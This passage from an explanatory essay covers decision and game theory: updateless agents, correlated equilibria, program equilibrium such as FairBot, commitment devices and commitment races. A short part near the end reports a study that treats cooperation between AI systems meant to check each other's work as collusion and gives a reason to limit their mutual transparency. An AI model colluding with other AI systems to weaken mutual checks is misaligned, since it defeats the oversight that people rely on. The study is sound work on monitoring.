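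But the first computation can also be too short. After five steps, the agent might still believe nonsense and choose its policy based on it. Demski discussed this problem again in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent with poor early beliefs could choose a policy of thinking longer before making important decisions, but only if those beliefs were accurate enough for it to recognize how poor they were. He knew of no way to ensure this.

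The length of the first computation also determines which debts the agent pays when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent pays if that computation is too short to work out the digit. With a shorter computation, the agent pays on easier digits too, but it also has to give weight to wilder possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out.

Sometimes the agent learns too much almost immediately. Demski imagines a designer who examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. An agent that picks its policy before working out whether it exists will plant the flowers. But an agent that starts with sense data or axioms about itself may infer that it exists before it can pick a policy, and it then has no reason to plant them.

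Commenters on Demski's 2017 post suggested ways to avoid picking a single length for the first computation. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems of this kind at the beginning and settle its response to each as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise the problems. Richard Ngo asked whether an even shorter computation could decide how to use the short one. Demski preferred to look for a method that respected human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent might hand control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

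Demski called his procedure "just a dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how long the first computation should be. He also thought that no length would make it work in the following problem. The procedure makes the agent experiment occasionally, so that it doesn't cling to false beliefs it never tests. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but crossing at any other time is safe. If the agent could prove that crossing was disastrous, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would blow up. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that follow from their own provability, then lets the agent prove that crossing is disastrous, so it avoids a bridge that it could have crossed safely. A shorter first computation only delays this proof. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful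 checking.

### What the agent has to give up

Soto thinks that no procedure can fully combine the benefits of learning with those of ignoring what one has learned. An agent can use a fact only by letting its choice depend on it, and others may then exploit that dependence. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

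*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) gives an example in which the conflict would disappear. If you know that a certain digit of pi will only ever be useful to you for answering a question on a television quiz, you can commit to calculating it for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards, so that it won't affect any other decision. Usually, though, you don't know in advance which facts will be useful or who will try to exploit your knowledge of them.

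Soto therefore regards Demski's procedure as about the best available. He pictures a small, slow-learning agent that recommends policies to a large, fast-learning one. The large agent might keep paying Omega for a long time, until the small one learned enough to stop recommending it. In a comment on Demski's post, Soto argued that adding more stages, as Ngo had suggested, wouldn't remove the trade-off. An agent could know exactly what to learn before picking a policy only if it had already thought everything through or had been lucky in its starting beliefs.

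Nesov replied that the issue was more about the order in which an agent does things than about a trade-off between learning and not learning. If a fact depends on someone else's decision, and that person wants to know how the agent will respond to it, the agent should keep its response simple enough for them to work out, which may mean taking the fact into account later. He thought that an agent that simply acts on the latest information has a different problem. It has stopped following the policy it shares with its other possible selves, so anyone who works out that policy learns nothing about what the agent will do.

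Nesov's reply works well for Drescher's problem. An agent that always one-boxes can learn what is in the box, or anything else, and gives up only the $1,000 in the small box. Soto's objection matters more when a good policy would have to allow for many different discoveries. Suppose the predicting machine is broken in 1% of games and then fills the large box at random. The agent could one-box unless it discovers that the machine is broken. This exception is worth $1,000 in one game in a hundred, or $10 on average. But it also makes the agent harder to predict, because a working machine now has to predict whether the agent will mistake it for a broken one. If this costs the agent the million in more than one game in 100,000, the agent would do better without the exception. Ana and Ben faced a similar choice when they considered letting new evidence reopen an award. The agent can also include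 the exception only if its first, short computation considers the possibility of a broken machine. Otherwise the agent may later discover the fault and still have to leave the $1,000 behind.

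## Agreeing to recommended moves before or after seeing them

The program in the payment contract tells one of two agents to pay. Since the 1970s, game theorists have studied a more general arrangement, in which a neutral mediator draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player which move to make. All the players know the probabilities beforehand. They may see their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them, or they may have to accept or reject the arrangement before seeing them. Game theorists define a separate kind of equilibrium for each case.

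### Advice that players want to follow

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). A mediator's probabilities for recommending each combination of moves form a correlated equilibrium if each player, after seeing their own recommendation, wants to follow it as long as the others follow theirs.

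*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both players cooperate, they get 7 each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 3. A mediator chooses with equal probability between three outcomes (both cooperate, only Row defects, or only Column defects) and privately tells each player their own move. If Row hears "defect", Column must have heard "cooperate", so Row gets 9 by obeying and 7 by disobeying. If Row hears "cooperate", Column is equally likely to have heard "cooperate" or "defect", so Row expects (7 + 3)/2 = 5 from obeying and (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 from defecting. Row therefore obeys in both cases, and so does Column. They average 6⅓ each, compared with 5.4 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently. The recommendations have to be private because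 if Row knew that both players had heard "cooperate", Row would defect and collect 9.

To state the condition in general, let p(r, c) be the probability that the mediator recommends move r to Row and move c to Column. Let u(r, c) be Row's payoff when they make those moves, and let r′ be a move that Row might make instead of r. In a correlated equilibrium, for every r and every r′,

Σ_c p(r, c) u(r, c) ≥ Σ_c p(r, c) u(r′, c).

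The symbol Σ_c means we add up the terms for all of Column's possible moves, keeping r fixed because Row has already seen it. The left side measures what Row gets by obeying r, and the right side what Row gets by playing r′ while Column obeys. Dividing both sides by the total probability of r would turn them into Row's expected payoffs after hearing r. Column has inequalities of the same form. With more than two players, c stands for the moves of everybody except Row.

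### Signing up without looking

In the second kind of equilibrium, which goes back to Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, the mediator asks each player to commit or stay out before showing them anything. A player who stays out can make any move but never learns what the mediator would have recommended. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player wants to commit, given that the others do. For Row, this means that for every r′,

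Σ_{r,c} p(r, c) u(r, c) ≥ Σ_{r,c} p(r, c) u(r′, c).

Because Row has seen nothing, we now sum over every combination of r and c. The left side is Row's expected payoff from signing, and the right side is Row's expected payoff from staying out and playing r′ when Column has signed and obeys.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review named after Aumann's paper, point out that adding up the first set of inequalities over all r gives the second set. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore also a coarse one. The reverse is true if each player has only two moves. Then playing r′ throughout differs from obeying only when the mediator would have recommended the other move, so the comparison is the same under both definitions. The two attitudes can differ only in a game with more moves.

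### Rock-paper-scissors with wasteful ties

In a constructed example, two players play rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 5 and the loser gets 0, while a tie gives each player 1. Together they get 5 when somebody wins but only 2 when they tie. If both choose at random, each wins, ties and loses a third of the time and gets an average of 2.

A mediator could prevent ties by picking one of the six untied outcomes at random. If both players sign up, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 2.5. If Row stays out while Column signs, Column is equally likely to play each of the three moves, so Row expects (5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2 whatever Row plays. Each player therefore wants to sign if the other does, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

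Now suppose Row can look first and hears "rock". Column must have heard "paper" or "scissors", with equal probability.

| Row's move after hearing "rock" | If Column plays paper | If Column plays scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Row does best by switching to scissors. The same argument applies to the other two recommendations, so a player who sees the recommendation before agreeing to it will never want to follow it.

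The players want to sign up for advice even though they would always want to disobey it once they see it. This is possible because Row has to see the recommendation to know which way to switch. Suppose Row stays out and always plays scissors. Compared with signing up, Row gains 0.5 when the mediator would have said "rock", loses 2 when it would have said "paper", and gets the same when it would have said "scissors". On average Row loses 0.5.

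If Column expects Row to switch, Column will want to switch too. When both replace their recommended move with the one it beats, the same player wins as before, and they still average 2.5. But then each could gain by switching again, and they never reach a point where both want to keep their moves.

### Why better advice doesn't help

The mediator could try different probabilities, but every correlated equilibrium of this game pays each player exactly 2.

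If we take any correlated equilibrium and change rock to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock in both players' recommendations, we get another correlated equilibrium with the same payoffs, because the rules treat the three moves alike. Making the same change again gives a third. The average of the three is also a correlated equilibrium, because the inequalities that define one still hold when we average the probabilities, and it gives each player the same payoff as the original.

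In this averaged version, Row's chances are the same after every recommendation. If both players obey, they tie with probability t, Row wins with probability w and Column wins with probability l, where t + w + l = 1. Suppose Row hears "rock". Obeying is worth 5w + t, switching to scissors is worth w + 5l, and switching to paper is worth 5t + l. Row obeys only if

5w + t ≥ w + 5l and 5w + t ≥ 5t + l.

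Column's constraints are the same with w and l exchanged:

5l + t ≥ l + 5w and 5l + t ≥ 5t + w.

Adding Row's first constraint to Column's first gives 2t ≥ w + l. Since w + l = 1 − t, the probability of a tie, t, must be at least 1/3. Adding their second constraints gives w + l ≥ 2t, so t is also at most 1/3. Therefore t is exactly 1/3, and the players' payoffs add up to ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4. Row's first constraint then requires w ≥ 1/3, and Column's requires l ≥ 1/3. Since w + l = 2/3, both equal 1/3, and each player gets 2.

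The ties are wasteful, but they keep players from switching. A player told to play rock is tempted to play scissors instead, and resists only if the other player is likely enough to have been told rock too. Players who decide whether to follow each recommendation after seeing it therefore need as many ties as they would get by choosing at random. Each gets 0.5 less than by signing in advance.

*On the Value of Correlation* (2012) measures losses of this kind by the enforcement value, which is the highest total payoff in the game divided by the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium. The enforcement value here is 5/4.

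The loss depends on the payoffs. In the ordinary version of rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement could benefit both. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that this version has many coarse correlated equilibria, including one in which the players always tie, but each player's expected payoff is zero in all of them. In other games the loss can be arbitrarily large. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) gives an example with an adjustable payoff k, in which the best correlated equilibrium always has a total payoff of 1 and the best coarse one has a total payoff of (k + 1)/2.

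Countries may also benefit from agreeing to recommended moves before seeing them. In *Coarse correlated equilibria in an abatement game*, Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) study a standard model in which countries decide how much pollution to cut. They prove that countries can do better than the Nash equilibrium if they commit to following advice before they see it, but not if they can reconsider afterwards.

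### Whether to sign if the other player might not

In the rock-paper-scissors game, a player risks nothing by signing alone, as long as the other player stays out and sees no recommendation. The lone signer makes each move a third of the time and gets an average of 2, whatever the other player does. If players who stay out choose at random, the expected payoffs are:

| | Column signs | Column stays out |
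|---|---|---|
| **Row signs** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row stays out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A rock-paper-scissors player who stays out of the arrangement loses its benefit, because avoiding ties takes two coordinated moves, while an agent that stayed out of the payment contract could still benefit from the other's commitment. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg observe that when every player in a game has a dominant move, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for everyone to make that move. A mediator of this kind therefore can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the players agree to its recommendations before seeing them. To help, it would need some way to treat signers differently when somebody stayed out.

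People may refuse to sign even when signing is a best reply to the other player signing. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested this in a laboratory with a game adapted from Moulin and Vial. Each player has three moves, and the only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. The mediator offers to choose at random among that outcome and two others, one paying 5 to Row and 2 to Column and the other the reverse. If the other player signs, signing is worth 10/3 on average and staying out is worth at most 8/3. Most people rejected the offer and played the equilibrium that pays 3. Individuals offered a choice between a certain 3 and a lottery with the same three payoffs took the lottery.

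The researchers suggest that subjects may have disliked unequal results or found it too risky to rely on the other player. The payoffs make the second explanation plausible. Under the rules in the definition, a player who signs while the other stays out and makes the equilibrium move expects 5/3, but would get 3 by staying out too. Signing is better only if the other player signs with probability above 2/3. A coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees that signing is worthwhile when the other player is certain to sign, but it doesn't give either player a reason to expect that.

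### What holds a player who has signed

In the rock-paper-scissors game, Row could sign, look at the recommendation and then switch moves. If Column obeys, Row gets 3 and Column only 0.5. The definition of coarse correlated equilibrium leaves out this option because it assumes that a player who signs must obey. It only compares signing and obeying with staying out and choosing a move without seeing the recommendation.

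Row can still be tempted to switch when choosing a policy before seeing the recommended move. If Column will obey regardless, switching has an expected payoff of 3 under Row's prior and obeying only 2.5, so even an updateless Row will switch. As with Ana and Ben, sincerity is better for Row only if the other player is perceptive enough. If Column would detect a plan to switch more than half the time, and would then stay out and play at random, Row should be sincere.

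When people are free to ignore recommendations, they seem to notice this kind of temptation. In one of Duffy and Feltovich's treatments, 80% of the time the mediator told both Chicken players to cooperate, and the rest of the time it told one to defect and the other to cooperate. If both had obeyed, they would have averaged 6.8 each, more than in any of the other treatments. But a player told to cooperate could expect 8 from defecting and about 6.6 from obeying, if the other player obeyed. Subjects followed these recommendations less often than those from the mediator who was equally likely to choose each of three outcomes.

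A mediator can bind the players by moving for them. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg interpret coarse correlated equilibrium this way: a platform or a cartel acts for people who have delegated their decisions to it. Row can't switch to scissors if the platform plays Row's move, but the players have to trust the platform to use the probabilities it announced.

Players could also agree to a fine for disobedience, as Ozdogan and Saglam (2021) propose in *Correlated equilibrium under costly disobedience*. Everybody obeys in equilibrium, so nobody pays it. In the rock-paper-scissors game, a player gains 0.5 by switching, so a fine of 0.5 is enough to make the tie-free arrangement work. With a smaller fine f, the first pair of constraints in the proof requires ties with probability only (1 − 2f)/3, and the players can get 2 + f each. For example, a fine of 0.2 reduces the share of ties to a fifth and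 raises each player's payoff to 2.2.

Small fines don't help with the payment contract, because the agent the program names will refuse to pay unless the fine is at least 4.

The working-paper version of *Correlated Equilibrium Under Costly Disobedience* also lets players choose their own penalties before the mediator makes recommendations. In some games, choosing no penalty is a mistake for every player, whatever the others choose, while in others no player can ever do better than by choosing none.

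*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) describes two rules for games in which players make several moves in turn. Under the first, a player can commit to a whole plan before the game starts. Under the second, the player decides before each move whether to accept the mediator's next recommendation without seeing it. The player can then stop accepting recommendations partway through the game, but must still follow each accepted recommendation once the mediator reveals it.

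## Programs that sign only if the other program signs

B is tempted to stay out of the payment contract because, if A has signed, A must pay whether or not B signs. A could remove this temptation by signing only if B signs too. The condition depends on B's signature, not on the name the program will print, so it doesn't let A refuse an unwelcome result.

Such a condition is hard to state without going in a circle. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each shop would have to charge $50 less than the other. If A and B instead each promise to do whatever the other does, more than one outcome fits, because they keep their promises whether both sign or neither does.

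### Comparing the two programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circle by making the condition depend on the other player's program instead of that program's decision. In his model, each player submits a program that will choose the player's move. Programs are files, so one can read another's text before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

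For the payment contract, Tennenholtz's program would look roughly like this:

*If the other program's text is identical to this one's, sign the contract, and pay 4 if it names this program's owner. Otherwise, do not sign.*

If A and B both submit it, the texts match, both programs sign and each player expects 3. If B submits any other program, A's program finds a difference and doesn't sign, so B gets 0 if its own program doesn't sign and expects −2 if it does. Both are worse than 3, so B has no reason to deviate, and neither does A. B can't cheat with a program that signs and then refuses to pay, because the refusal would be in the program's text, which would no longer match A's. The tournament programs that checked only for a promise to cooperate could miss a clause like that.

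The players still have to submit their programs before they know too much about the result. The matching programs are an equilibrium only if the probability that the contract names A is between 2/7 and 5/7, the same limits as before. Outside that range, one player would do better with a program that never signs. Signing only if the other program signs protects A from signing alone, but it doesn't give A a reason to sign a contract it expects to lose from.

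The method is also fragile. Suppose B's programmer puts the two instructions in the other order: "If the texts differ, do not sign. Otherwise, sign." The programs still do the same thing, but their texts differ, so neither signs and both players get 0. An extra space would have the same effect. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each fund would rather clean up its own town than fight global warming, but both would prefer an agreement under which they both fight global warming. Each system may need code for its own fund's causes, in which case their programs would never match. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but the list would cover only those that somebody had thought of.

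### Signing when there is a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot reads the other program and cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms for whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. In the payment contract, FairBot would sign if it could prove that the other program would sign, and it would never sign alone as long as the axioms prove only true statements.

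It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each is waiting for a proof that the other will sign, and it seems just as consistent for both searches to fail as for both to succeed. Löb's theorem settles the question. It applies to any statement X for which the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true". According to the theorem, the axioms then also prove X itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

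1. If the axioms prove that A's FairBot signs, B's FairBot will find the proof and sign. The same is true with A and B exchanged.
2. Let X be the statement "both FairBots sign". Anyone who has a proof of X can turn it into a proof that A's FairBot signs and a proof that B's FairBot signs.
3. So if X is provable, each FairBot will find the proof it needs, and both will sign. In other words, if X is provable, then X is true.
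4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the two programs and simple facts about proofs, so the axioms can prove the conclusion of step 3. By Löb's theorem, they also prove X.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof, and both sign.

Löb's theorem gives us X in step 4 by using the kind of self-reference that Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems. We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms prove "if L is provable, then X". They also prove "L is provable", because the proof of L can be checked. Together these give a proof of X, and we assumed that if X is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, then X is true. This statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and X follows.

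The result depends on FairBot needing a proof before it signs. A more trusting program might sign unless it can prove that the other program will refuse. If we replace "sign" with "refuse" throughout the five steps, they show that two of these programs both refuse.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that stop searching after checking all proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, both defect. If it is high enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that they cooperate.

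Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code is worded differently. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use different programming languages and, within limits, different axioms. But each has to be able to prove what the other will do, which may be impossible if the other program is large and disorganised. This is a reason to have a small program do the signing, as Nesov suggested with his delegates.

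FairBot also signs with a program that signs unconditionally, although it gets only 3 by signing and could get 5 by refusing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also demands a proof that the other program would refuse to sign with a program that always refuses. PrudentBot signs with FairBot and with copies of itself, though signing with its copies requires slightly stronger axioms for the second proof. It exploits programs that sign unconditionally by refusing to sign with them, so an agent that might meet PrudentBot has another reason to make its commitment conditional.

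### Signing after a trial run

A program could also run the other one to see what it does, but if both do this, they get stuck in the regress that led Nesov to propose contracts. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against his and copies the opponent's move.

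Suppose both players use this program and ε is 1%. Each run has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 100 runs on average. The last run signs without simulating the other program, the run that was simulating it copies that decision, and so on back to the first, so both players sign. The method resembles tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

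A player who refuses to sign gets 5 if the other program signs outright, so refusing is worth 5ε, or 0.05 when ε is 1%. Signing is worth 3. A program that signs with probability x has an expected payoff of 5ε + (3 − 5ε)x, which is highest at x = 1 if ε is below 60%. This assumes that the opponent's program can't tell a simulation from the real game, since otherwise it could sign in every simulation and refuse in the real game.

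Simulation is easier to implement than proof search and works with programs that are hard to interpret. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that it treats any two programs the same if they behave the same. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε simulations multiply faster than they end. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can stop at the same point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

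### Mediators and lawyers

If A and B both trust a third party, they don't have to read each other's programs. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that make moves for the players who choose to sign up, and can base those moves on who has signed. For the payment contract, a mediator could announce that it will run the program and make the named agent pay only if both have signed. Signing is then worth 3 if the other agent signs and 0 if it doesn't, while staying out is always worth 0, so A can no longer lose by signing alone. The mediator in a coarse correlated equilibrium can't respond to who has signed, so it would make a lone signer pay.

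The mediator can also abuse its position. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an auctioneer who sees all the bids and then inserts a false one to make the winner pay more. A mediator that ran the payment contract before sign-up closed could sell the result to A or B.

Kalai and colleagues asked how much conditional commitment can achieve in general. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by hiring a tough one or handling the case alone. The commitments are not circular, because a flexible lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type and not to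 what the other lawyer does.

The general result is a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a proof that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them down to. The devices are voluntary, meaning that a player can decline to use one and make an ordinary move that the other player's device can't detect in advance.

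Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs, but it covered only payoffs that players can get by randomising independently. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two firms that can each enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise independently, the most they can both expect is 2⁷⁄₉, by each entering with probability 5/9. If they could agree to draw lots to decide which of them enters, each would expect 5.

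To hold the lottery without a mediator, each firm submits a number between 0 and 1. Their devices add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either firm picks its number at random, the result is random too, whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. A and B could use the same lottery to decide who pays. Neither could cheat by secretly running the program early, because the result would depend on both numbers. Each would have to choose a number without seeing the other's. The working paper describes a way to do this with single bits. A player publishes the product of two large primes to represent 0, or of three to represent 1, and reveals the factors later. Strangers in regions that can't communicate couldn't exchange numbers, so they would still need a program whose output is already fixed.

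### What the players must see and what must bind them

These methods make different assumptions about what the players can see, but all of them need a way to enforce what the players have signed.

| Method | What has to be visible | What has to be binding |
|---|---|---|
| Identical programs | The other program's exact text | Each player's program makes its move |
| FairBot | A text about which it can prove the necessary facts | Each player's program makes its move |
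| Simulation | A working copy of the other program | Each player's program makes its move |
| Mediator | Who has signed, but only to the mediator | The mediator moves for signers as it announced |
| Commitment devices | Which device the other player chose | Each player's device makes its move |

Weightt-an asked how anybody could know that the giant, messy agent would follow the contract. Program equilibrium assumes that each player knows the program it has read will make the other's move. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to provide this assurance. An agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the stated program, though in 2023 this made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower. Alternatively, others can monitor the agent and penalise it for cheating, but this works less well if the agent could occasionally gain an enormous amount by cheating.

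The players may not need to be certain about each other's programs. Suppose A's program signs if it predicts that B's will, and the prediction is right with probability d. B then expects 5d − 2 from signing and 5(1 − d) from refusing, so signing is better if d is above 70%. When d is 70%, B's signing raises the probability that A's program signs from 30% to 70%. This increase of 40 percentage points is also the threshold for committing to the payment contract.

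Language models can predict some programs more accurately than this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with all names replaced by meaningless ones. Predicting whether a program will sign could be harder, because its decision may depend on the code of the program predicting it, and its author may want to mislead.

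*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies partial transparency, where each program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulations where successful programs became more common. The researchers were interested in AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. They regarded cooperation between such systems as collusion, and the result as a reason to limit what the systems know about each other.

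### Agreements between parties with secrets

A player may have to reveal private information before the other can agree to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which one country proposes a division of some territory to another, and they go to war if the second refuses. The first country doesn't know how strong the second's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes an offer that a strong country will reject. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find out which of two places is vulnerable to a sneak attack. So it keeps them out, and if its army is strong, there is a war that both countries would have preferred to avoid.

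Conditional commitment solves the problem if the second country can make admitting inspectors conditional on the first binding itself to a fair division and no attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices that can reveal information on such conditions. An equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome in which each player expects, given their private information, at least as much as the others could hold them down to. An earlier theorem in Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) also required that nobody could gain by lying about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because their players can verify what the others reveal.

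They also give a version for programs, based on Oesterheld's, in which a player can gain only a little by deviating. If each program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Showing someone your program may also reveal your secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices had agreed to release.

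This theorem doesn't make the payment contract work once an agent knows the result, because its players choose their devices after learning their private information. An agent that has secretly run the program and seen its own name can get 0 by staying out, so it won't pay 4 in any equilibrium.

### Which contract to sign

The folk theorems also allow many equilibria. Two programs that never sign are in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by submitting a program that signs alone. Programs that do sign need not treat the players equally. Suppose a variant of the payment contract always binds B but uses a fair coin to decide whether A is bound. A then expects 4 and B expects 0.5. Each could submit a program that signs this variant only if the other's program is identical, and B would have no reason to deviate, since B would then get 0 instead of 0.5. If the coin excused A 60% of the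 time, A would expect 4.2 and B would expect 0. B would do better to refuse any terms that favoured A more than this.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices need substantial coordination to achieve more than the players could guarantee themselves. They suggest a default, such as the outcome with the highest total payoff, which for the payment contract would be 3 each. But A has no reason to accept this default if it thinks B would settle for 0.5. FairBot doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because it tries to prove that the other program will sign a particular contract, and its programmer has to choose that contract. If A's program will sign only the variant that favours A, and B's will sign only the original contract, neither signs and both get 0.

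## Two bargainers who each want to commit first

If A submits its program first, and B can read it before submitting its own, A can settle that disagreement in its own favour by insisting on the variant of the payment contract that is worth 4 to A and 0.5 to B. B will accept because 0.5 is better than nothing. But B would have liked to do the same to A. When each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to, the agents are in a commitment race. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described such races in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

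### Throwing out the steering wheel

Kokotajlo's main example is Chicken, the game that Duffy and Feltovich's mediator tried to improve. In the usual story, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. With the same payoffs as before, and swerving in the place of cooperating, the table is:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
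| **Row goes straight** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve, since swerving then yields 3 and crashing yields 0. Row can therefore pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window. If Column sees this, Column swerves and Row gets 9. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo worries about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He says they are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to any credible threat, as Parfit's islander did before he made himself a threat-ignorer. Whichever of them commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

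In Kokotajlo's sense, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose that on Monday, Column works out that Row will throw out the steering wheel on Tuesday, and commits to swerving. Row acts a day later but still wins the race, because Column took Row's commitment into account while Row ignored Column's. Agents in regions that can't communicate can also race in this way, as long as they can predict each other.

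The surest way for an agent to be first is to commit before thinking about the other agent, but that is when it knows least about what it is committing to. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless decision theory amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent that wants to win these races has a reason to adopt one before it has thought much. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

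A constructed example shows how the race to commit can do harm. Suppose each driver can either throw out the steering wheel without looking at the other car or look first. A driver who sees that the other's wheel is gone will swerve. If both look first, they play the ordinary game, in which each goes straight 40% of the time and has an expected payoff of 5.4. If Column commits without looking with probability x, Row's expected payoff is 9(1 − x) from committing without looking and 3x + 5.4(1 − x) from looking first. Row therefore does better by committing without looking if x is below 6/11.

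In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each commits blindly with probability 6/11 and expects a payoff of about 4.1. They crash about a third of the time, compared with 16% when neither can commit. The ability to commit makes both drivers worse off, although either would gain from being the only one who had it.

A driver can also defend against a commitment by refusing to learn of it, for example by wearing a blindfold, as one commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested. Throwing out a steering wheel has no effect on a driver who can't see it, so if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has reason to do it. The commenter also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that whether the scanner helps depends on what the other driver is likely to do, so the two can still crash if each guesses wrongly about the other's equipment.

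If agents can only predict each other, one can get the effect of a blindfold by not simulating the other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could easily resist another's influence this way, by committing before it simulated the other. Within four days, its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might have a more limited use. When both sides race to commit, it might keep a small overlap in their demands from leading to disaster.

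### Racing to choose the contract

Nesov thinks agents can prevent these races by following contracts that nobody has computed yet. He regards a commitment race as a failure to establish a lasting contract.

In Chicken, the contract could be a program that prints the name of the driver who may go straight. If it is equally likely to name either driver, each expects (9 + 3)/2 = 6, which is better than 5.4. An agreement that both will swerve would give each driver 7, but each would be tempted to break it. Neither driver would want to disobey the program, because the driver it doesn't name gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight.

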